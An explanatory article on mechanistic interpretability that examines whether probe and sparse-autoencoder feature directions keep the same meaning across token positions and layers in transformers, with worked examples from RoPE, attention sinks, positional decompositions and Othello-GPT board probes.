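# Position-dependent feature meanings in transformers and what they do to interpretability claims

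## What it would mean for a feature to keep its meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its outputs. Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models, and much of it assigns meanings to patterns in that activity. For instance, a researcher finds a pattern that appears when a model processes a false statement and labels it "falsehood". Other researchers then apply the label to longer texts, to later words in a text and to other layers of the network. The original experiment usually doesn't show whether the label still fits in those cases, so that has to be tested separately.

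### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the sequence, counted from the start, is called its token position. For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer in the model's stack adds its output to this vector, so the residual stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

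Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several heads, each of which brings information from earlier positions to the current one, weighted by how well a "query" vector at the current position matches a "key" vector at each earlier position. Many models encode word order here with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

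Labeling individual neurons, the single coordinates of an activation vector, mostly fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature here is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors in activation space, instead of neurons. The dot product of a direction with an activation (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) is used to measure how strong the feature is.

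There are two common ways to find directions. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from activations; a linear probe uses one direction and a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each activation x from a few active units out of a large set, in the form

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction, and nearly all of the strengths fᵢ(x) are zero for any given x. One such unit is a latent, and the whole set is a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of a layer with 512 neurons.

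Other methods deal with causes. Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input to see what difference it makes. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task, such as working out which of two people a pronoun refers to.

### Claims that assume a fixed meaning

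The claim "this direction encodes truth" mentions no token position, layer or surrounding text, and readers naturally take it to apply to all of them. It is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a substantial fraction use the hypothesis mainly to justify their methods. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) likewise traces much work on steering and alignment to the premise that concepts correspond to stable directions. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) points out that the hypothesis predicts one global direction per feature, but most validation uses data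 similar to the data that supplied the direction. Success on such data shows only that the representation is approximately linear locally, which is true of any smooth function.

Saying how much a latent matters is the same sort of claim, with a number attached. The number normally comes from removing the latent and averaging the damage, and an average is informative only if the individual effects are similar. Saying that a head is in a circuit obscures position even more. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) write in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic methods assume a head in a circuit contributes equally at every position of the input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, which makes a single decision about each connection for all token positions and so cannot detect whether the model uses a connection at different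 positions for different inputs.

The most consequential claim is probably "this probe detects X", where X might be lying. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, warn that a direction that correlates with factuality in some contexts may not measure it in others, so a lie detector built from that direction could be unreliable. They say the usual interpretation of sparse autoencoders rests on a fundamental assumption that features have "consistent meanings throughout the sequence". The formula above makes this assumption, since its directions dᵢ have no index for position.

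There is a decent argument that the assumption ought to hold. The same weights operate at every position, so a component that picks up a property along some direction at position 10 will use that same direction at position 1,000, and would miss the property if it lay elsewhere. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose that one linear readout recovers a property in every context, where a context means a text together with a position in it. Then the information about that property lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts. If the subspace is a single direction d, the activation in context c splits into

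h(c) = α(c)d + η(c)

where the strength α(c) may vary, d may not, and η(c), which holds everything else, is perpendicular to d. As a check, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear readout in place of the usual linear one. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations managed only about 20%, which fits the idea that linear readouts are what force a linear arrangement.

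The theorem's weak point is its premise that a property has a single readout that works in every context, which is already most of what anyone would mean by a stable meaning. The theorem does not establish which properties have such a readout.

### Two tests

A direction keeps its meaning across a set of positions or layers if, at each of them, the same reading indicates the same property and pushing along the direction has the same effect. These are separate requirements. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a representation has formed (a linear function can recover the property within a stated error tolerance) from whether it is used (intervening on the representation produces the matching change in the output). They also argue that either claim is well defined only if it names a model, a location, a feature and a data distribution. Token position is not listed separately, so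 an author has to remember to include it in the location.

For the reading test, write h(t, l) for the residual stream at token position t after layer l. The direction d passes for a property F if

P(F | d · h(t, l) = s, t, l) = P(F | d · h(t, l) = s)

for every reading s and every position and layer under consideration. In other words, somebody who knows the reading learns nothing further about F by also knowing where in the text and the network it came from.

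The effect test adds a multiple of the direction to h(t, l), runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the unmodified output. The direction passes if the same addition changes behaviour in the same way wherever one makes it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the same change.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measure the expression of a concept by P, the total probability of the tokens that put it into words. They prove that, for a small push, the change in P is the product of three factors. Capacity is how far the push moves the logits in any direction. Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for P to change. It equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is about a fifth as large when P is 99% as when P is 50%. Alignment is the correlation between how much the push changes each token's logit and whether that token belongs to the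 concept. Capacity and responsiveness are standard deviations and cannot be negative, so only alignment can turn promotion into suppression.

Their worked example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed along a direction for green at each position and estimated the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. Capacity was highest at the final position, more than three times that of earlier ones. But alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier, and pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect. The same vector's effect therefore varied widely with its position in the sentence. Across 16,000 longer contexts, 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect of a push by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it.

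If the effect test required a direction to have an equally large effect in every context, hardly any direction would pass, and the failures would often occur only because "green" was an unlikely word in that context. A reasonable test would require the same kind of change and treat its size separately. A reversal of sign is much more serious than a smaller effect.

Even "the same kind" of effect needs a careful definition. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from many contexts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and recorded the change in the logits each time. Few latents produced one consistent direction of change. Some of this inconsistency is expected, because a latent that supports copying should favour whichever word the prompt calls for. Its effects will scatter across the vocabulary even though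 it performs the same operation each time. Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, and they call latents that carry a fixed piece of information, such as something to do with Paris, value-like. For a pointer-like latent, "the same effect" has to mean the same operation, and comparing logits alone will wrongly classify its effects as different. Value-like latents did show more structure, though usually over several output directions rather than one.

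A direction that passes one test cannot be presumed to pass the other, for reasons Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A direction for reading and a direction for pushing are different mathematical objects, even if a computer stores both as the same list of numbers. If the activation space is redescribed so that its first axis is stretched by a factor of two, the pushing vector's first coordinate must double to keep the push the same, while the reading vector's must halve to keep the reading the same. Treating the two vectors as interchangeable requires a choice of geometry that papers seldom state. Calling two pushes the same also requires a stated scale, since residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer and a fixed vector becomes a relatively smaller push.

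Much of what an ordinary linear probe picks up is evidently useful for detection but nearly useless for steering. When Shafran and Geva confined probes to the directions to which the model's output is most sensitive, median steering performance rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

### Changes that look alike

A result can differ between two positions for at least three reasons, and researchers do not always distinguish them. The following examples are invented.

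The direction may stand for something else at later positions, which is a change of meaning in the strict sense. For example, it might give high readings on people's names in the first hundred tokens of a document and on computer code after the thousandth. A researcher who labelled it from short texts would call it a name direction, and that label would be wrong for every long text.

The reading test above can also fail because the property is more common, or its signal stronger, at some positions than at others. Suppose a direction represents "this token is inside a quotation", and a reading of 2 is nine times as likely inside a quotation as outside, at every position. If 10% of tokens near the start of documents are inside quotations, a reading of 2 there implies a 50% chance of a quotation. If half of the tokens further on are inside quotations, the same reading there implies 90%. The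 test fails even though only the frequency of quotations has changed. Sampling equal numbers of cases with and without the property at each position before comparing corrects for this. A difference in signal strength can also make a strict reading test fail. If readings for quotations average 2 early on and 1 later, with 0 for everything else, a threshold of 1.5 will miss most of the later quotations, although the direction still separates them from other tokens. But if rescaling the readings separately at each position removes the disagreement, the problem is calibration, which in the notation of Saurez and colleagues means that α has changed and d has not.

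The third cause is the researcher's choice of where to measure. Suppose a team tests a "false statement" direction at the full stop in one set of sentences and at the last word before it in another, and finds that it works only in the first set. They might conclude that the direction behaves differently in the second set. In fact the direction is the same in both, but the model finishes assessing a statement only when it reaches the full stop.

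*Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to study a chat model's personas, reads latents at the five tokens that separate one speaker's turn from the next, and at the words "you" and "I". When a latent is active at several of these positions, the study keeps only the figures from the position with the highest mean activation. This is a sensible way to get one number per latent, but it would hide the difference if a latent stood for one thing at a line break and another at "I".

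### Position in the definition of polysemanticity

Earlier definitions of polysemanticity mentioned only the neuron and what it responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, indexes a neuron's activation by token position. It defines a neuron as polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts, each with its own inputs and token positions of interest, such that the neuron's activation is large in both cases and intervening on those activations influences the behaviour associated with both concepts. Neither the activation condition nor the intervention condition is well defined until the token positions are specified.

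A neuron can be polysemantic at a single position. The one that Bricken and colleagues describe could respond to both Korean and HTTP requests at position 50. Positional polysemanticity is narrower: one direction stands for different properties at different token positions, like the invented name-and-code direction. In contextual polysemanticity, the property a direction stands for depends on the preceding text. To establish either kind, a researcher has to identify the second property. If a reading merely stops predicting the first property, it may have become uninformative, which is a problem for probes but doesn't give the direction a new meaning.

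A more radical option is to give up on fixed directions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) defines a learned feature as a linear component of the residual stream at a specific layer and position, with a separate vector for each layer and position. This definition assumes nothing about stability, but a label found at one position then implies nothing about the next.

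Positional changes in a feature's meaning are harder to distinguish from contextual ones than the definitions suggest. The thousandth token of a text has 999 tokens before it and the tenth has nine, so comparing early and late positions in ordinary documents also means comparing different contexts. An experimenter can place the same sentence at several positions, or keep its position fixed and vary the preceding text. The first control never fully isolates position, because moving the sentence later requires adding text before it.

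## How position enters a transformer's activations

A direction can represent one property at position 10 and another at position 1,000 only if the rest of the network can distinguish the two cases. This is difficult because each layer applies the same weights at every position.

### One set of weights for every position

Take the invented direction that stands for people's names early in a text and for computer code later on, and call it d. An MLP neuron that reads only d · h turns equal readings into equal outputs, so it will treat late code as if it were a name. To avoid this, the neuron has to read something else in the vector as well. Say that a second direction p reads 0 at early positions and 1 at late ones, and that readings along d stay between 0 and 10. Two neurons could then compute

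ReLU(d · h − 10 p · h) and ReLU(d · h + 10 p · h − 10)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first neuron passes on early readings and outputs zero for late ones, while the second does the reverse. Later layers receive names and code separately, although both arrived along d.

Positional polysemanticity is possible, but it requires a position signal p in the residual stream and a nonlinear component that combines p with the reading along the ambiguous direction d. A linear readout only adds the contributions of d and p, so position can change the total but not what each unit of d contributes. Positional polysemanticity also requires extra neurons wherever the model uses d, so it is probably uncommon. A model can often instead represent a property that can be read the same way at every position. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello, does this by coding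 pieces relative to the player about to move.

The invariant-subspace theorem of Saurez and colleagues formalizes this argument. The proof considers a linear readout of a property, w · h(c), where w is a fixed vector and h(c) is the activation in context c. If two contexts should produce the same output, then w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0, so their activations differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The readout therefore depends only on the activation's component along w, whatever the context.

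This is correct, but it describes the readout more than the activations. Let w = (1, 0, 0), and suppose the model writes a property along d₁ = (1, 5, 0) at early positions and along d₂ = (1, 0, 5) at late ones. The readout gives 1 in both cases, so it works at every position. But the two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 1/26, and a component that reads the second coordinate will respond only to d₁. Pushing activations along d₁ late in a text could therefore have side effects that the model's own late signal doesn't have. The theorem supports the reading test for a probe along w but doesn't settle the effect test.

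Their result on attention is more informative. Suppose that each position j holds a property with strength αⱼ along d. A head then adds to position i the vector

(aᵢ₁α₁ + aᵢ₂α₂ + …) M d

where aᵢⱼ is the attention that position i pays to position j, and M is the product of the head's value and output matrices. If the head puts weights of 0.7 and 0.2 on two positions with strengths 2 and 1, and the property is absent elsewhere, the copy arrives with strength 1.6. Position can change the weights and hence the strength. It can't change M d, so the head delivers the property along the same direction at position 10 and at position 1,000.

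That holds for each head separately. A layer has many heads, each with its own M, and their combined output is s₁M₁d + s₂M₂d + …, where s₁, s₂, … are the strengths. If the first head does most of the copying early in a text and the second does most of it later, the direction of the sum will change with position but stay within the span of M₁d, M₂d, …. Saurez and colleagues say they can't predict when an invariant subspace will shrink to a single direction. They also concede that properties that act by influencing where a head attends may not be invariant at all.

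Layer normalization rescales a vector before a block uses it. Another of their proofs shows that this maps the direction d to another fixed direction and divides its strength by the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. If something makes the vectors larger at certain positions, readings of every other property will be weaker there.

Saurez and colleagues compare the activation for a class name, such as "France", with activations for descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, the name's activation matched descriptions of its own class better than those of other classes in 97.6% of attention heads for animals and 86% for cartoon characters. When the names' vectors were used as a classifier without further training, the best single head reached 83% accuracy on countries and 52% on emotions. These results are decent evidence of invariance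 to wording, but the experiments don't place the same words at different positions, so the case for invariance to position still rests on the architecture.

### Learned vectors, rotations and the causal mask

Attention does not by itself account for the order of its inputs. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that if an attention block has no position mechanism, shuffling its inputs shuffles its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Designers therefore have to add position information.

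The older method, which GPT-2 and BERT use, is to learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's vector at the input:

h(t, 0) = e(xₜ) + pₜ

Here e(xₜ) depends only on the token and pₜ only on its position. Every later component receives a mixture of the two.

Most recent open models use RoPE, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, according to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair b at position t by the angle tω_b. In the standard version ω_b = 10000^(−2b/n), where n is the number of coordinates in the query. The first pair turns by one radian per token and the last pairs turn thousands of times more slowly (a pair that completes a full circle returns to where it started, so one pair alone can confuse different distances). Write Rₜ for the whole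 rotation at position t. The match between a query at t and a key at s is

(Rₜq) · (Rₛk) = q · Rₛ₋ₜk

which depends on s − t alone. A query at position 10 and a key at position 7 get the same score as identical vectors at 1,010 and 1,007. RoPE leaves the values alone and adds nothing to the residual stream. It influences which tokens a head copies from, but the head copies the same thing from them as it would without RoPE.

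The rotation does mix position with content inside the score. If each pair of coordinates has a length μ and an angle φ, its contribution to the score is

μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)ω + φ_k − φ_q)

The angles φ come from the content of the two tokens, so a change of content can have the same effect as a change of distance. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) therefore describes RoPE as modulating interactions between contents, unlike methods that add position as a separate term.

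Some 2026 models use less RoPE or none. According to Li's survey, GLM-5 rotates 64 coordinates and leaves 192 unrotated, while Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding and gets order information from a recurrent component whose memory decays.

Absolute position still gets into RoPE models, partly through the causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. The token at position t has t tokens to attend to, counting itself. If a head spreads its attention evenly and the first token carries a marker of strength 1, the head's output contains the marker at strength 1/t, which is 0.1 at position 10 and 0.001 at position 1,000. Later layers can compute absolute position from this strength, even though no attention score depended on absolute position.

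*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tries to separate the mask's contribution from position information already in the residual stream. It measures how much absolute-position information a head has beyond what RoPE supplies, then removes the mask and measures again. Without a mask, every position attends to the same number of tokens, so any information that remains must come from the residual stream. The split is approximate because removing the mask also changes the activations of a model trained with one.

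A causal mask alone can give a transformer position information. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, studied masked transformers with no position encoding and found that vectors at nearby positions resemble each other more than vectors at distant ones. The pattern appeared even in networks with random weights. The similarity likely arises because neighbouring positions draw on nearly the same earlier tokens. The mask also biases the model toward the start of the text, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) concludes that this bias grows with the number of attention layers.

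### The first token

A feature's ordinary label is least likely to hold at the first token. In many models, that token's vector has a few extremely large coordinates, called massive activations. These usually accompany attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, including two Qwen3 models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

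The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. This matrix moves nearly any token's vector toward one particular direction. An early MLP block then squares the vector's component along that direction, greatly amplifies the result, and writes it into a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks when attention and MLP blocks are counted separately, this happens in block 4, and the large values persist until block 62 cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the effect mainly to the MLP block of a single layer, which can make the first token's activation hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

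Normalization then removes most of what distinguished one first token from another. A few coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's length, so dividing by that length shrinks the others to almost nothing. The middle layers receive nearly the same input at the first position whether the text begins with "Paris" or "The". After normalization, a direction that detects names at position 50 will give about the same reading for every first token. It no longer indicates whether the token is a name, though it hasn't acquired a second meaning. In a probe on the raw residual stream, the large coordinates can instead shift the reading even when their weights are small. If one coordinate is 3,000 and its weight is just 0.01, it adds 30.

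Massive activations don't depend on RoPE. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports them in GPT-2, which has learned position vectors, as well as in Pythia and Llama. Each model has its own fixed set of affected coordinates. Besides the first token, full stops and line breaks can also acquire massive activations, because in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much as a first token does.

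The anomaly may be weaker in models with newer designs. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, an extra normalization step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without worsening the model's text predictions. In the small pilot experiments of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate on the attention output reduced the mean largest value by 52%. The attention sinks remained in both cases, so the first token still has an unusual role.

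### Separating position from context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, provide a simple way to measure how much of an activation depends on position. They run many texts of equal length through a model and write the vector for text c at position t, in a given layer, as

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

The first term, μ, is the average activation over all texts and positions. The position term, pos_t, is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context term, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The last term, resid, is the remainder. The averages exclude the first token, which would distort them.

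The following figures are averages over layers, and the ranges cover different collections of text.

| Model | How it encodes position | Rank of positional part | Relative norm | Cosine between pos and ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors at the input | 11.4–11.7 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | learned vectors at the input | 12.5–12.6 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | penalty on distance in attention scores | 10.0–10.2 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
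| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 8.7–9.4 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

The rank estimates how many dimensions the pos_t vectors occupy. In every model it is tiny compared with the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Within those few dimensions, the vectors trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, as t increases. The relative norm compares the strength of the positional part in its strongest direction with the strength of the full activations (after removing μ) in their strongest direction, so a value of 0.84 doesn't mean that position explains 84% of the variance.

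At least in BLOOM, most of pos_t seems to reflect position itself rather than changes in how often people write certain things at different points in a document. Song and Zhong fed the model random tokens, which have no such pattern, and found nearly the same structure, with a rank of 10.4.

The averages combine layers that differ widely. In GPT-2 the relative norm on web text is 1.00 at the input, 0.97 at layer 8, 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at the end. In Llama 2 it rises from 0.04 at the input, which contains no position signal, to 0.15 at layer 1, as expected if attention brings position in. From layer 1 on, nearly all of Llama 2's positional part lies along a single direction, although its estimated rank is about 9. This might come from massive activations at early full stops and line breaks, which Song and Zhong didn't exclude.

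Song and Zhong conclude that position and context vectors are nearly orthogonal. Their figures support this for GPT-2 and BERT, but Llama 2's cosine is two to three times the roughly 0.1 they give for random vectors. Most current open models encode position more like Llama 2 than GPT-2, so it seems unsafe to assume that position and context separate cleanly in them.

In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Llama-4 Scout. They filled its context with 64 copies of the same 2,048-token block and compared the vectors at the last token before each copy's end marker. The input vectors and the unrotated queries were identical across copies, but the residual stream vectors differed and grew less alike with each layer. At the output, the ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, while their order and probabilities fluctuated.

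RoPE can't fully explain these differences, although Huber and colleagues attribute them to it. Its effect on attention scores depends only on the distance between tokens, and those distances are the same within each copy. If later copies could attend to earlier ones, their contexts differed. Otherwise, the cause must be rounding error or some other part of the model that depends on absolute position. The experiment still shows that identical words can have noticeably different vectors in different parts of a long input.

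### How position can mislead a probe

Position can make a probe fail without changing what its direction means. Imagine a probe for false statements with direction w, of length 1, and a threshold of 2. Its training texts were short. At position 20 its readings average 1 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so it works well. In terms of the decomposition, a reading is

w · h_{c,t} = w · μ + w · pos_t + w · ctx_c + w · resid_{c,t}

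and the second term shifts every reading at position t by the same amount. Suppose that this term is 0 at position 20, and that pos_400 has length 30 and a cosine of 0.05 with w. The shift at position 400 is then 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. True statements there average 2.5 and false ones 4.5, so the probe will label most true statements as false. A cosine of 0.05 would normally count as nearly orthogonal, but the positional vector is long enough for it to matter.

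This is easy to fix without labels. Averaging the activations of many texts at each position gives an estimate of pos_t, which can be subtracted before applying the probe. The readings at position 400 then return to 1 and 3, and the old threshold works again.

Subtracting the average distorts the readings if false statements are more common at some positions than at others. Suppose they make up 10% of statements at position 20 and 50% at position 400. The higher frequency alone raises the average reading at position 400 by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Subtracting the average would also remove this 0.8, leaving true statements at 0.2 and false ones at 2.2, barely above the threshold. The texts used to estimate pos_t therefore need the same balanced sampling as any other comparison between positions.

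Subtraction works only if position adds the same amount to every reading. Suppose true statements average 1 and false ones 3 at early positions, but true statements average 3 and false ones 1 at late positions. If both kinds are equally common, the mean is 2 everywhere. The positional part then has no component along w, so subtracting it doesn't change the readings, and the probe gets most late statements wrong. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the value of the other. Song and Zhong's decomposition puts the whole interaction into resid.

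A milder interaction changes only the scale. A head that spreads its attention over more tokens late in a text might write the same property at half the strength, so that late readings average 1 for true statements and 2 for false ones. Subtracting the positional mean moves these to 1.5 and 2.5, which are on the correct sides of the threshold of 2 but half as far from it as the original values. Doubling that distance restores the original values. No such adjustment can correct the reversed probe unless its user knows to swap the labels at late positions.

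Several ordinary parts of a transformer can produce interactions. RoPE combines content and distance inside a single cosine, normalization divides every reading by a quantity that may vary with position, and MLP neurons can use a position signal as a switch, like the pair described earlier. There is also some evidence that models rely on their positional component, since *Deconstructing Positional Information* reports that removing it harms performance more than removing random vectors of the same length. This is a reason to subtract pos_t only from the copy of the activations that the probe reads, not from the model's own activations.

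It's hard to say how large the interactions are in practice. Song and Zhong describe resid as not negligible but don't study it closely. Measuring resid wouldn't give the size of the interactions, because resid also contains everything specific to a single token, such as the difference between "cat" and "dog" at the same place in a text. To isolate an interaction, a researcher needs the same tokens at different positions, ideally with labels for the property being studied.

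### Latents that track position

Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream also learn latents that track position. The simplest case is the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small, where every activation is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. A researcher can compute every combination and see which latents respond to position regardless of the token. In one autoencoder with 24,576 latents, only about 50 do. Each covers a range of positions, because neighbouring position vectors are so similar that giving each its own latent would be wasteful.

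Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for latents that track position throughout Gemma 2 2B, a model with RoPE and no position vectors at its input. They focused on dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which many researchers had suspected were flaws in autoencoder training. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they computed the rank correlation between the reading along each latent's direction and the token's distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last full stop. They counted a latent as tracking position if the correlation was above 0.4 or below -0.4. Latents that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model, while those that track the start of the sentence or paragraph are prominent only before layer 10.

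These latents seem to reflect something in the model itself. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder, it learned hardly any dense latents. The paragraph latents also ignored line breaks that the experimenters had inserted, so they appear to follow real paragraph boundaries. The residual stream therefore contains several versions of the signal that a position-dependent code would require. Correlations can't show whether any component uses this signal to switch the meaning of another direction.

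The sentence latents also show a limit of Song and Zhong's method. Sentences begin at different token positions in different texts, so averaging over texts at position t largely cancels any signal that tracks distance from the last full stop. Subtracting pos_t therefore leaves that signal in resid. If a probe's direction overlaps with it, the probe's readings will drift within each sentence, and correcting them would require averaging by distance from the last full stop.

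## Features coded relative to the turn or to order in a list

Researchers studying Othello-GPT, the board-game model mentioned earlier, found a probe that works at some positions and gives reversed answers at others. Whether the model's directions change meaning with position depends on the labels used for the probe.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello's two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but does not directly show who owns each disc now.

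*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-layer model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square of one move, so a token's position is the move number. The model never received the board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with 27–29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The model seemed to track the board but not to represent it linearly.

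Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly.

| Probe | Labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
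|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Guessing each square's most common state at each move gives 61.8% accuracy. Li and colleagues' linear colour probes reached 77–80%, slightly better than those in the table, but also stopped improving after the first few layers.

### Why a linear colour probe fails

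If the first move is position 0, black is about to move at odd positions and white at even ones. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The disc's colour is then the product p·m, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

| Player to move | Disc | p | m | p·m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
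| black | white | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| white | black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| white | white | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the residual stream holds p along one direction and m along another. Any linear readout of the two has the form

score = A·m + B·p + b

where A, B and b are fixed numbers. To detect black discs, the score must be positive in both black rows and negative in both white rows. The scores in the black rows are A + B + b and −A − B + b, which add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The scores in the white rows are −A + B + b and A − B + b, which also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of A, B and b satisfies both conditions. A linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right. (The 75% in the earlier table isn't a consequence of this, since that figure includes empty squares.)

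A hidden layer solves the problem easily. The expression

ReLU(m + p − 1) + ReLU(−m − p − 1)

equals 1 for black discs and 0 for white ones. Since non-linear probes succeed in practice, the activations must contain information about whose turn it is as well as about ownership.

A linear colour probe can also succeed if it is trained and tested on only one player's turns. At odd positions p is always +1, so colour and ownership are the same, and a probe trained there will learn the "mine" direction and label it "black". At even positions the same direction gives a high reading for white discs. If the probe were right about 99% of discs at odd positions, it would be wrong about roughly 99% at even ones. Training on odd and even positions together makes the examples cancel out. Subtracting positional averages wouldn't help, since this interaction ends up in Song and Zhong's residual term.

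The derivation assumes that the model stores p and m but not their product. An MLP block could compute p·m and write it along a third direction, and a linear colour probe would then work. Othello-GPT apparently doesn't do this much, probably because it has little use for absolute colour. For instance, a move to C4 is legal if D4 is "yours" and E4 is "mine". This rule is the same for both players, so one neuron can check it at every position. With directions for black and white, the model would need a neuron for each player and a turn signal to choose between them.

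The attention heads fit this account. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to "my" moves and others that attend only to "your" moves. Because the players alternate, such a head switches between attending to even and odd positions each time the sequence grows by one token.

### What the colour probe was reading

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether an accuracy of 75% suggests that the model has a partial linear representation of colour. The test used a floor, which is the accuracy available from a simple description of the input without any of the model's activations. The description recorded which player had placed each disc and ignored every later flip. Classifiers given only this description classified 80% of squares correctly, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model tracks flips. With "mine"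 and "yours" as labels, the floor was 81% and the linear probe's accuracy was 99%.

This result applies only to the linear readout. In Garg's analysis, a non-linear colour probe still closed 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The activations contain information about absolute colour beyond disc placement, as the product derivation predicts, but it can't be read from a single direction.

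### Editing the board

High accuracy shows only that the relative directions pass the reading test. For the effect test, Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 cases, each with a partial game and a target board on which one disc's owner was switched. They added the direction for the new owner to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the target board's N legal moves with the model's N most likely predictions, and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

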